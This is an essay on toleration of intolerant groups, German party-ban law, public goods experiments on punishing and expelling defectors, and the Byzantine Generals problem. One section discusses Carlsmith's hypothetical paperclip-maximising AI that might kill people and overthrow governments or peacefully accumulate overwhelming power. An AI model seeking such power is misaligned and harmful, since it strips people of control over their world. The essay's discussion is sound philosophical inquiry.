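According to Pennanen, Quong gives two reasons why the state may sometimes restrict what an unreasonable citizen does. The first is the stability of the liberal order. A reclusive community such as the Amish hardly threatens it, but a politically active group might. The second is that nobody has a right to be unreasonable. Rights exist to uphold the ideal of free and equal citizens, so they don't protect activities meant to deny it. Nazis therefore have no valid claim to free speech when they spread hatred. Parents who send their children to an illiberal religious school are a mixed case, because some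 of their aims are reasonable and the state has to weigh those.

In *Unreasonableness and Rights*, Steiner objects to Quong that the state may prohibit unreasonable conduct because it violates other people's rights, not because it is unreasonable. If marching Nazis beat up a shopkeeper, his right not to be beaten is enough reason to stop them. If they march without violating anyone's rights, Quong has to appeal to their aims to justify stopping them, which comes close to restraining them for their beliefs. Steiner's view avoids this problem but requires an independent theory of what rights people have, which people also disagree about.

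Quong's second argument also justifies less interference than it seems to. The state still needs a reason to stop someone who has no right to march, just as the farmers needed a reason to shut the gate on a raider that had forfeited its right to trade. Badano and Nuti report in *Under Pressure* that Quong keeps a strong presumption against interference and would curtail basic rights only when stability is under real threat.

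They think a society that sets a high threshold for restricting rights and then waits for someone to cross it still doesn't take those rights seriously enough, because it does nothing to make the restriction unnecessary. Threatening to restrict rights may also backfire. Badano and Nuti cite research on white supremacist groups in the United States, whose members began to mobilise because they felt that mainstream society had rejected them. (That evidence comes from people who did join, so it doesn't show how many others a threat might have deterred.) The risk may be greater with people who don't see themselves as enemies of liberal democracy, because the state may turn them into enemies by treating them as such. Badano and Nuti believe most supporters of right-wing populist parties are in this group.

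They propose that ordinary citizens have a duty to press the unreasonable people they know, such as relatives and colleagues, to change their minds. Nobody has to do this at every opportunity, but someone who hardly ever does it is at fault. This is one way public opinion could do what Popper hoped it would.

### Party bans in Germany

Judges in Germany have had to turn these ideas into a legal test. Article 21 of the German constitution lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", which the court understands as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describes a ban as the sharpest weapon a democratic state has against an organised enemy, but a double-edged one.

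The case concerned the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* that an attempt to ban it, begun in 2001, failed chiefly because the domestic intelligence agency had informants high up in the party. It is hard to judge a party's aims fairly if some of its leaders are working for the state. In 2013 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, applied again for a ban.

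The court's own summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), sets out how the judges reasoned:

1. They examined the party's aims. The NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", and would have taken most of their rights away from foreigners, migrants and minorities. The judges found this incompatible with human dignity and democracy.
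2. They examined its conduct. A ban is not a means of prohibiting views, so a party must actively and systematically work towards its aims. The NPD did.
3. They asked whether it might succeed. The state doesn't have to prove a specific danger, but it needs weighty indications that success is at least possible. The judges found none, and unanimously refused the ban.

The party had fewer than 6,000 members and had won 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election. It held no seats in the federal or state parliaments, where other parties had refused to form coalitions with it. It had also tried to dominate particular places, but the judges could identify only one success, in the tiny village of Jamel.

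The Federal Constitutional Court might have banned the NPD if the party had used violence. The court sees a weighty indication that a party could achieve its aims if the party uses force, or if it creates an "atmosphere of fear" in a region that could stop people from taking part freely in politics. The judges accepted that some NPD members had intimidated people, but left those cases to the police and the criminal law. An act can therefore justify restraining the person who commits it even when it is not enough to justify banning the party.

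The third step was new, because when the Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party of Germany in 1956, it held that a party could be unconstitutional even with no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. The court abandoned that rule in 2017, which brought German law closer to Rawls's view. But the NPD fits poorly with his hope that liberty converts the intolerant, since the party had enjoyed the protection of a democratic constitution for more than fifty years and still wanted to abolish it.

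After the judgment, parliament amended the constitution so that the court could cut off public money from a party with such aims, even one with no realistic chance of achieving them. In January 2024 the court used this power to exclude the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), from state funding for six years. Unlike a ban, which would have kept the party out of elections and taken away some of its supporters' say, this exclusion lets it still campaign and win seats. It seems reasonable to require less evidence of danger for the milder measure.

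A drawback of the 2017 test is that a court can't ban a party until it is strong, when a ban may do great damage. The Alternative for Germany, a much larger party on the right, won 20.8% of the vote in the federal election of February 2025. That June the Social Democrats voted to prepare an application to ban it. Success is clearly possible for a party of that size, so a court would have to decide mainly on its aims and conduct. A ban would also remove a party that about ten million people voted for. This is close to the dilemma that Rawls said philosophy couldn't resolve.

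### Agents with alien values

Carlsmith applies liberal tolerance to agents whose values are much stranger than a sect's. The title of his essay, *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), refers to an imagined AI system that wants only to make paperclips. Carlsmith separates two fears about such a system. It might kill people, steal from them and overthrow their government. Or it might gain power in some other way and use the world's resources for things that humans find worthless. Only the first kind of behaviour would make it an aggressor, and people may do things in self-defence against an aggressor that they could not otherwise justify.

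Carlsmith isolates the second fear by supposing that his law-abiding sect of paperclip lovers prospers and will never break the basic rules. Its members are cleverer and better organised than other people, and their honest trade makes everyone else richer. But they own more and more of the economy, and within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined.

Even then, he thinks the others may compete with the sect but not use force against it. He compares the contest to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, not to a country defending itself against an invader. He argues that the more values people treat as grounds for coercion, the more they are asking for violence, uniformity, or violence to impose uniformity.

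The paperclip sect is the reverse of the NPD, which had hostile aims but no power to achieve them.

| | Little power | Great or fast-growing power |
|---|---|---|
| **Would leave others free** | Stamp collectors | The paperclip sect |
| **Would end others' freedom** | The NPD | Rawls's fast-growing sect |

On Rawls's view and the German test, only the group at the bottom right might give the others a reason to restrain it as a group before it uses force. That group is hard to tell apart from the one above it. Carlsmith can stipulate that the paperclip sect will always keep the rules, but its neighbours would have to judge whether it will from its record and from what its members say to one another. If they judge wrongly, they will either persecute an honest group or wait too long to restrain a dangerous one.

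Carlsmith also limits what an agent may do in private. He calls wishes about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences". A liberal gives such wishes no authority, so a neighbour who hates noise music can't stop someone from playing it in her own home. But parents may not torture their children at home, and others may enter to stop them, because crossing that boundary prevents a worse violation inside it. Under this view, the cruel man who keeps every agreement therefore keeps his freedom as long as he has no victims, including people who were never party to those agreements.

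This depends on who counts as a possible victim and what counts as someone's own space. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor staple makers. He also expects that people will one day be able to make digital minds suffer on a home computer, and thinks owning the computer wouldn't excuse this. He concedes that liberalism can't be a "neutral arbiter" on questions like these, and he doesn't claim that reason alone would bring a sadist and his neighbours to agree.

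### Who decides who is intolerant?

One danger is that powerful people will call their opponents intolerant to silence them. The political philosopher Anthony Laden, whom Pennanen quotes, warns that unequal power may distort our judgement when we dismiss a group's claims as unreasonable or as whining, even if we are arguing in good faith.

People hostile to a minority can also use the paradox of tolerance against it. Badano and Nuti describe how Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, repeatedly invoked women's rights and the rejection of homophobia when she attacked Muslims. They also discuss Switzerland's 2009 ban on building minarets, the towers of mosques, which arguably violates freedom of religion. Anyone who defended that ban as protecting a liberal society was using Popper's argument against people who wanted to build minarets.

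The reply is to insist on evidence that anyone can check. Rawls pointed out that Locke and Rousseau both limited toleration because they thought certain believers or atheists would endanger public order. He thought experience could correct their mistake. Aquinas wanted to execute heretics because he thought corrupting someone's faith was worse than forging money. That belief was a matter of faith, so no experience could have shown him he was wrong. A rule that requires proof of hostile conduct and real danger would have made the minaret ban very hard to defend.

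It also helps to have someone other than the accuser judge the evidence. The German state twice tried and failed to ban the NPD, even though the judges in the second case thought the party's aims were contrary to the constitution. That is good evidence that the test restrains the authorities, at least where the courts are independent. A ruler who controls the judges can satisfy any test, so citizens under such a ruler might be safer if no power to ban parties existed.

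### Only a truce among the like-minded?

Other critics doubt that tolerance with exceptions is really tolerance. If liberals exclude everyone who rejects their basic ideas, it isn't surprising that those who remain can agree. The political theorist Matt Sleat, discussed by Pennanen, compares this to sharing a cake. People working out fair slices can reasonably ignore a man who wants the whole cake, but that doesn't explain why they may force him to accept the result. Sleat argues that people who reject liberal principles still have to live by them, and that liberals haven't shown this to be consistent with those people's freedom.

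Liberals can answer that the intolerant still get a share. An intolerant sect keeps its worship, its property and police protection, and the others use force only when it tries to take their share. The people who remain also hold very different views. They include Catholics and atheists, people who think most of their neighbours are damned, and perhaps the paperclip sect, whose ideal future almost everyone else would find appalling. They have to agree only on a few limits to what they may do to one another.

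Sleat is right, though, that nobody can truthfully tell the man who wants the whole cake that he has agreed to the rules. Rawls would say that the man would have agreed to them in the original position, but people in that position don't know what they want, and this man does. An inclusive objective can give his interests the same weight as anyone else's when the others set the limits, but it can't guarantee that he will accept those limits.

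A truce is worth having for practical reasons. Carlsmith mentions that secure boundaries save resources that people would otherwise waste on conflict, and that free societies attract talented people, such as the European scientists who worked on the atomic bomb for the United States rather than the Nazis. But these benefits depend largely on the parties being roughly equal in power. If one becomes far stronger than the rest, it may no longer need the truce, and the others will be safe only if it has come to care about their boundaries for their own sake.

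## When does punishing or expelling a defector leave the others better off?

Someone has to enforce a truce, and doing so uses up part of its benefit. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, in which members of a group can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, including those who didn't pay.

Four players each have 20 tokens and have agreed to put them all into a shared pot. Each token in the pot earns every player 0.4 tokens, so the group gets back 1.6 but the contributor gets only 0.4. Each player therefore gains by keeping its own tokens and letting the others contribute. If all four keep the agreement, each ends up with 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens. If one defects, the other three end up with 60 × 0.4 = 24 each, and the defector gets 24 plus the 20 it kept, or 44.

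Suppose the three then expel the defector from the pot, leaving it with only its own 20 tokens. They still get 24 each, because the defector's share didn't reduce theirs, just as one more ship using a lighthouse leaves as much light for the rest. The defector hurt the others by not contributing, and expelling it doesn't change that.

The three do gain from expelling the defector if the members have to divide the pot. Suppose the pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players present split it equally. With four players, the payoffs are the same as before. But once the three expel the defector, they split 60 × 1.6 = 96 tokens and get 32 each, as much as if all four had contributed.

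| | Each of the three | Fourth player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pay | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| The fourth defects | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| They expel it from the lighthouse | 24 | 20 | 92 |
| They expel it from the divided pot | 32 | 20 | 116 |
| Nobody pays | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Expelling the defector from the divided pot moves 24 tokens from the defector to the other three players, so the total stays at 116. Expelling it from the lighthouse lowers the total by 24. Someone maximising total welfare therefore has no reason to expel it in either case, unless doing so changes how players behave in later rounds. A contract theorist needs less justification for expulsion, since the defector had those 24 tokens only because it broke the agreement.

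Sometimes a member harms the others by more than the share of the group's gains he takes. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) mentions clans in the highlands of nineteenth-century Albania, which had to avenge any wrong to a member and so were prone to blood feuds. A clan sometimes expelled a man whose recklessness made him a liability, and by custom it was then no longer responsible for his actions.

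A group can also gain by excluding someone who has done nothing wrong, so a gain from expelling an agent is not evidence that the agent defected. Suppose the fourth player owns only 10 tokens and pays in all 10. Each player then gets 70 × 1.6 ÷ 4 = 28 from a divided pot, and the other three would each gain 4 by expelling her. In the lighthouse case, they would each lose 4. She is much like Little, who couldn't offer Big enough.

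### How expulsion deters

If the players expect to meet again, the threat of expulsion can make it worthwhile to pay. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A player who always pays can expect 32 + 32δ + 32δ² and so on, which adds up to 32/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 44 once and then 20 in each later round as an outcast, for an expected 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Paying is at least as good when

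δ ≥ (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting, and the denominator is what it loses when the others expel it. The better off players would be outside the group, the less they lose by being expelled and the harder they are to deter.

| What an outcast gets each round | Chance of another round must be at least |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
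| 32 | Expulsion never deters |

An outcast might get 30 a round if it could soon persuade another cooperating group to admit it. This is why Hobbes's answer to the Foole depended on no other group taking the defector in.

The three could instead punish a defector by stopping their payments. The defector would then get 20 in each later round, so this deters it exactly as well as expulsion does, but the three would also get only 20 each. If they expel the defector and keep paying, they each get 24 from the lighthouse or 32 from the divided pot.

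So far we have assumed that the group catches every defector. If it catches only a fraction d of defections, and an outcast gets 20, paying is worthwhile when d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. With a 90% chance of another round (δ = 0.9), the group needs to catch only one defection in nine. But the threat of expulsion doesn't deter a Foole who has found a nearly perfect opportunity to cheat in secret, because for him d is close to zero.

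Nobody has to carry out a threat that deters everybody, so the players lose nothing through punishment. But they have to believe that the others would carry it out if someone defected.

### Who pays to punish?

Each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else. If a sanction makes a defector start contributing, the whole group benefits, but only those who impose it give up resources to do so. A member who contributes to the pot but never helps punish anyone is called a second-order free-rider.

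In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), the economists Fehr and Gächter used the lighthouse version of the game above and let players punish one another after each round. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. Players paid 1 token for each of the first two points they gave someone, and more for each further point.

If each of the three cooperators gives the defector one punishment point, the defector's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, which is less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. Each cooperator spends 1 token on this and gains 8 a round if the defector contributes from then on. But each would do even better if another cooperator gave two points in its place.

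Punishing in the last round brings the punisher no return, so a selfish player won't do it. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody fears punishment in that round and nobody contributes. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so a selfish player won't punish then either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. If all players were rational and cared only about money, and all knew this, nobody would punish or contribute.

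Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed how selfish players can use expulsion to keep cooperating until the last round. They begin with a fable about a tribe whose hunters share their meat with everyone, so nobody hunts. The elders decree that anyone who avoids the hunt must be driven out. The next day, a strong man named Uurguu stays home and argues that the others should forgive him, because they will all have more meat if he hunts with them tomorrow. To his astonishment, they expel him immediately.

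Uurguu's argument fails because of how the game ends. Everyone defects in the last round, so members get the same in that round whether the group is large or small, and they lose nothing by expelling someone just before it. Their threat to expel anyone who defects in the round before last is therefore credible. In earlier rounds they do lose something by expelling a good hunter, but the rule also requires expelling members who fail to expel a defector, and members who fail to expel those members. Each member votes to expel Uurguu to protect his own place. The outcast may return after a single round.

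Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's result requires strong assumptions. A member must lose more from being expelled than from cooperating, even when nobody else cooperates. In the four-player game, an outcast keeps 20 tokens, which is what everyone gets in the last round anyway, so the threat would fail unless expulsion also took away something worth more than 12 tokens. Members must also neither gain nor lose directly from expelling anyone. If they had to pay a tax to keep the outcast in jail, they would let him off in the last round, and cooperation would unravel. If they could seize his property, they would expel innocent people.

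Even with these assumptions, members in the last round don't care whether they expel a defector. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that "a little morality," meaning a small satisfaction from expelling wrongdoers, would make cooperation until the last round the only possible outcome. They add that altruism could have the opposite effect, since altruists might be unwilling to punish.

A group with an inclusive objective counts the defector's welfare in full. If it decides each case by what would then maximise total welfare, it will not expel anyone when it is too late for expulsion to do any good, and defectors will know this. To deter them, the group has to adopt a rule for its overall benefit and keep to it even in cases where it does harm. Harsanyi defended keeping promises in the same way.

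Expulsion also depends on members telling one another who has cheated. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) studies communities in which each person deals separately with several partners, and innocent members shun anyone they hear is guilty. A victim in such a community may prefer to cheat too, instead of reporting truthfully. If the community shuns the guilty forever, this temptation is so strong that partners can cooperate no more than they could if each pair enforced its own agreement. Shunning works better if the community eventually forgives the guilty.

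Real people may be more willing to report defectors than the selfish agents in that model. In an experiment by Kamei and Putterman (2015), players had nothing to gain by reporting a partner. Most cooperators still paid to report one who had defected, if the report could deprive the defector of future gains and help that person's next partner.

### When excluding a defector pays for itself

A member who excludes a defector from a shared pot immediately gets a larger share, so exclusion can be worthwhile even if the members never interact again. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) compares exclusion with ordinary punishment in a model where players tend to copy whoever earns more. In one version, each player in a group of five can put 1 unit into a pot, which triples before the members divide it.

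A single punisher among four defectors puts in 1 and gets back 3/5, so she loses 0.4 and also pays to punish the other four. Unless her fines are huge, the defectors end up better off than she does, so nobody copies her. A single excluder among four defectors keeps the whole pot of 3, which leaves her with 2 after her contribution, minus the cost of excluding four players. The defectors get nothing. If each exclusion costs her less than 0.5, she does better than they do, so other players will copy her and exclusion can spread.

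Excluders can also survive alongside cooperators who leave the excluding to them. Suppose each group of five has one defector, and excluding it costs 0.1. If the group has an excluder, the four contributors divide 12 units and each gets 3 − 1 = 2, except the excluder, who gets 1.9 after the cost of exclusion. If it has none, all five divide the 12 units, and each contributor gets 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. Within any one group, a cooperator does at least as well as an excluder. But an excluder always gets 1.9 because her group always has an excluder, while a cooperator averages less than that if more than a sixth of his groups have none.

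Ordinary punishers have no such advantage. Each time a few defectors appear, the punishers use up some of their own resources dealing with them, while the other cooperators benefit. The punishers slowly become rarer, until too few remain to stop the next defectors.

Sasaki and Uchida assume that finding out who defected takes little or no effort. If excluders have to spend effort on monitoring even when nobody defects, cooperators who don't monitor do better and cooperation is no longer stable. In their model, one person can also make the pot grow as well as five could, which is not true of hunting large animals. The advantage of excluding others comes entirely from dividing the pot among fewer people, so a lone excluder at the lighthouse gains nothing from having the light to herself.

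Groups can also keep defectors out from the start. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) reports a computer simulation in which cooperation lasted when every member had to agree to admit a newcomer, but not when anyone could join. In an earlier experiment with people, by Ehrhart and Keser, players could join any group they liked, so free-riders followed the cooperators around.

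### Fines in the laboratory

In 1992 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner published an experiment in which people who shared a common resource could pay to punish one another. The same people played together throughout, didn't know when the game would end and could build up reputations. Some of them could also talk face to face. The players did punish, but they may have done so because they expected to gain from it in later rounds with the same people.

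Fehr and Gächter tried to remove that motive. Their players knew there would be ten rounds, and the computer shuffled each round's list of contributions so nobody could build a reputation. In some sessions, the groups of four stayed together. In others, 24 people formed new groups at random every round, and the chance of meeting the same three people again in the next round was below 0.05%. In a further version, no two players ever met twice.

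The players punished anyway, and they punished most heavily those who contributed far less than the rest. Without punishment, 53% to 75% of players contributed nothing in the final round, but with it, average contributions stayed at 50% to 95% of what players had. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed everything they had in the final round, when selfish players would have contributed nothing. The same economists followed this up in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), again with people who knew they would never meet twice.

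Fehr and Gächter believe that anger explains why people punish defectors even when they gain nothing by it. Their example is the long queues at American petrol stations in 1979, when drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed in, and somebody shot and killed one of those who did. The drivers in a queue will probably never meet again, so nobody could have hoped to gain from teaching another driver to wait his turn. This is good evidence that people will enforce a rule at their own expense. But angry people may do far more harm than the offence did, and an objective that includes the man who pushed in has to count his death.

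Punishment can raise contributions without making the group richer. In the four-player game, the three punishment points that bring a defector down to 30.8 tokens take 13.2 from the defector and 3 from the punishers, a total loss of 16.2. If the defector then starts contributing, the group's total earnings rise by only 12 tokens a round. The group therefore needs two more rounds to come out ahead, and longer if the defector retaliates or has to be punished again. A short experiment may end before then.

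### Voting members out

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let players expel one another by vote. Groups of 16 students at Brown University played 15 rounds. Each student had 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar put into a shared pot earned each member 0.2 dollars. After each round but the last, members could vote to expel anyone in the group. If at least half of them voted against someone, that person moved to a second group for the rest of the game, with only 5 dollars a round, and each member who had voted for the expulsion paid 25 experimental cents.

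Groups that could not expel anyone contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% in the third and 8% in the last. When the same people played again and could vote members out, they contributed 83% in the first round and nearly 98% by round 12. Contributions also stayed high in groups that could vote members out from the beginning. When those groups played a second time, every remaining member contributed all their money in rounds 10 to 13.

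The groups expelled few people. Those that had first played without the vote expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Those that started with the vote expelled an average of 2.25, and 1.25 when they played again. Members could see how many votes each person had received, and those who got some votes but not enough to be expelled usually responded by paying more.

Each member's return from the pot did not depend on how many people shared it, so expelling someone brought the others no direct gain and often a loss. Expelled members had paid in about 6 dollars on average in their last round, which earned every other member 1.20 dollars. Voting also cost money. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that nobody would vote to expel if all players cared only about their own earnings and knew this about one another. The benefit of expulsion came from the contributions of the members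 who stayed.

Earnings were higher with the vote even counting the people who were expelled. A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a group expels two members and the other 14 pay in everything. Each of the 14 gets 140 × 0.2 = 28 dollars a round and the two expelled members get 5 each, for a total of 402. If all 16 stay and pay in a fifth of their money, each gets 14.40 and the total is about 230. With expulsion, then, the two expelled members each get 9.40 less and the others each get 13.60 more.

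A utilitarian could therefore endorse this kind of expulsion without reducing anyone's moral weight. Someone who asks whether each person could accept the arrangement would point out that the two outcasts end up worse off than they would have been without the vote. But they could have stayed in the group by paying, and would then have gained as much as the others.

But contributions collapsed in the last round, when nobody could be voted out any more, so the members hadn't learned to trust one another. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen predicted the same pattern for selfish players, though their model left out the cost of voting. Contributions fall much less at the end in groups whose members can talk to one another. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a variant in which players could vote people out only once, after round 5 of 15. In one version,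 they also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained, and the prospect of that vote made people contribute more beforehand.

In a group of 16, losing one member makes little difference to the others. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, tested expulsion in groups of six, where each loss matters more. They recruited 96 students in Bonn and gave each 10 tokens a round. Each token put in the pot returned 0.6 tokens to every member, whatever the group's size. Three votes were enough to expel someone from a group of five or six. Expelled members still received 10 tokens a round but took no further part.

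These groups were much harsher. They expelled nine people in the first of ten rounds and 33 by the end, about a third of all players. After the early rounds, the remaining members contributed more than 80% of their tokens. If we count expelled players as contributing nothing, the figure was around 70%, still well above the level in groups without expulsion. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues report that average earnings also rose, although in one comparison of whole groups the net effect was only weakly significant, at the 7% level. The published version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2010), adds that contributions were not significantly higher in the first and last rounds.

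Whether a small group gains from expelling people depends on how badly it would have done with them. If a group of six expels two members and the other four contribute all their tokens, the four get 24 each and the two expelled members get 10 each, for a total of 116. If all six stay, the total is 60 plus 2.6 for every token they contribute, which reaches 116 when they contribute about 36% of their tokens. So the six should not expel anyone if they can keep contributions above that level without doing so.

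In both experiments, the threat worked on people who could understand it and afford to pay, but it would have no effect on someone who could do neither.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose such a system. In each round, players chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. Most chose the group without sanctions at first. After seeing how the two groups fared, nearly all moved to the one with sanctions, including people who had been free-riding. This makes it harder to say that the cooperators forced the system on everyone else, although a vote at the start might have rejected it.

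### Punishing the wrong people

People can also punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with punishment in sixteen cities. In some cities, many players punished people who contributed more than they did, which researchers call antisocial punishment, and contributions there rose much less than elsewhere or not at all. The motive may be revenge for earlier punishment, or resentment of people who make others look bad.

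Votes seem to protect cooperators better than fines that anyone can impose alone. A few players at Brown voted to expel high contributors, but they never came close to half the group. The groups expelled only the lowest contributor or the two lowest together. Oddly, players who contributed less themselves cast more votes against low contributors. The protection from voting depends on most members being cooperators, and it would fail in a group where most people resent those who contribute.

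Punishment may also be a poor strategy for the punisher. Dreber and colleagues (2008) let pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each could cooperate, defect or pay to punish the other. The option to punish made people cooperate more often but didn't raise average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended not to use it. They usually responded to defection by defecting themselves, which cost them nothing extra. Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008) analysed the same three choices mathematically in *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment* and reached a similar conclusion. In their model, the prevailing strategy was generous tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move but sometimes cooperates after a defection.

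When two people interact, refusing to cooperate with a defector affects only the defector, so these results apply better to merchants trading in pairs than to a group that shares a lighthouse.

### Do the gains survive the costs?

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments so far on whether punishment leaves groups better off. Earlier experiments had usually varied one or two features of the game at a time, which made it hard to explain why their results differed. Combining them in a meta-analysis doesn't solve this, because the experiments also differed in their procedures and players, and researchers may not have published disappointing results. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk.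 They recruited 7,100 people online and compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment.

Each group's earnings were measured on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody paid and 1 is what it would earn if everybody did. Both the cost of punishing and the losses of those punished are subtracted from these earnings, so they are the right measure for an objective that includes every agent.

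| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On average, then, people contributed more but earned less, although the fall in earnings in the second wave was just short of statistical significance. The four-player game shows how this can happen. If contributions rise from 73% to 80%, the four players together contribute 5.6 more tokens a round. Each extra token adds 0.6 to their total earnings, for a gain of about 3.4 a round. A single punishment that destroys 16.2 tokens cancels nearly five rounds of that gain.

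But results varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, which tested 20 new versions of the game several times each, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Whether players could talk to one another was more than three times as important for predicting the result as any other feature. Talking may help a group agree on what it expects from everyone, so that people don't punish arbitrarily or all punish the same person. Longer games made punishment more useful only when players could talk. The option to reward people also helped.

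The size of a fine relative to its cost to the punisher made almost no difference, although many researchers had studied it. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the 20 new versions, given the rules and how groups did without punishment. As a group, the academics did no better than the public, and nobody did as well as a fairly simple statistical model. Someone who introduces fines because they worked in another group should therefore expect to be wrong quite often.

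None of these games allowed expulsion, so they don't show whether it works better than fines under the same conditions. The two experiments with votes suggest that it might, since both found higher earnings overall, but they involved a few hundred students at most and didn't let them talk to each other. Expulsion by vote also differs from private fines because it needs several people to agree and warns the target before doing any damage. A fine that needed a majority vote might do just as well and leave everyone with access to the pot.

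There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Sasaki and Uchida cite an experiment in which young fishers took fewer fish from a shared stock when they could ostracise one another. They also cite a field study of a fishing group whose members pooled their profits and worked efficiently. Members watched each other closely, and someone who cheated could lose access to joint work, such as the search for promising spots. These conditions favour exclusion, because the members divide what they earn and can easily see who is working. It is harder to know how much the threat of exclusion contributed to the group's success, since people who already trust one another may be more willing to pool their profits.

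### Ostracism and bad rules

A group can use ostracism to enforce almost any rule, including one that makes all its members worse off. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six players and two rounds. In each round, everyone gets 100 if all six do the sensible thing and 25 if all six follow a pointless custom. Someone who breaks the custom while the others follow it gets 40. Without ostracism, all six would do the sensible thing in both rounds and get 200 each.

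Suppose that players expel anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, and that an outcast gets −150 in the second. A player who breaks the custom alone gets 40 − 150, or −110, in total. If she follows it, she gets 25 in the first round and 100 in the second, when nobody can punish her any more. So all six follow the custom and get 125 each, even if they would all prefer to abandon it.

Whether someone counts as a defector may also depend on whose scheme they are judged by. During the British miners' strike of 1984, strikers and their neighbours expelled men who supported the rival union from football teams, bands and choirs, and boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate them. The strikers could argue that these men would enjoy any gains from the strike without sharing its hardships, while the men could reply that they had never agreed to strike. Evidence that ostracism kept other miners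 from going back to work would not settle which side was right.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples of bad customs include a group of traders who shun black workers. An employer who hires a black worker risks losing his trade with the others, so he may refuse even if he has no prejudice himself. If he hires the worker anyway, he is a defector, because he takes the benefits of the traders' scheme while breaking its terms. An inclusive objective can still favor hiring the worker, because it also counts the workers whom the traders left out when they made the rule.

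## How do groups of artificial agents deal with members that defect?

A group has to identify a defector before it can fine or expel it. Engineers who link computers into one system often can't tell which machine is faulty, because a broken or hijacked machine may send conflicting information to the others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) examines how the working machines can still agree on what to do.

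"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes the machines in a computer system as generals camped around a city. A commander sends each of his lieutenants an order by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A machine counts as a traitor based only on its conduct, so the term covers both a machine with a faulty chip and one that a thief controls.

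### Agreeing without finding the traitor

Three generals, one of whom is a traitor, can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that loyal lieutenants all act alike. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that his order was to retreat. The first must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second truthfully reports his order to the first. The first has heard the same two messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever the first reports. So one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

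Four generals can cope with one traitor by following this procedure:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of the three orders he now knows about, including his own.

If a loyal commander orders an attack and the third lieutenant tells the other two that the order was to retreat, those two each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they attack. If the commander is the traitor, and tells the first two to attack and the third to retreat, the three loyal lieutenants end up with the same three reports, so they all attack. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the traitor is the commander or the third lieutenant, but attacking is right in both cases.

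Lamport and colleagues proved that coping with f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of two of the six, but three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Even agreeing only to attack within ten minutes of one another requires just as many generals. The procedure also needs many more messages as f grows, from 9 for four generals with one traitor to 156 for seven generals with two.

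Byzantine fault tolerance does not exclude traitors. A traitor can still use the network and take part in decisions, but its messages can't make the loyal members disagree with each other. The other members must run extra machines to get this protection, and they lose the guarantee if a third or more of the members are traitors.

Lamport and colleagues also showed that if nobody can forge a signed message, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. Lieutenants can then show each other the signed orders they received, and two different orders signed by the commander prove that he is a traitor.

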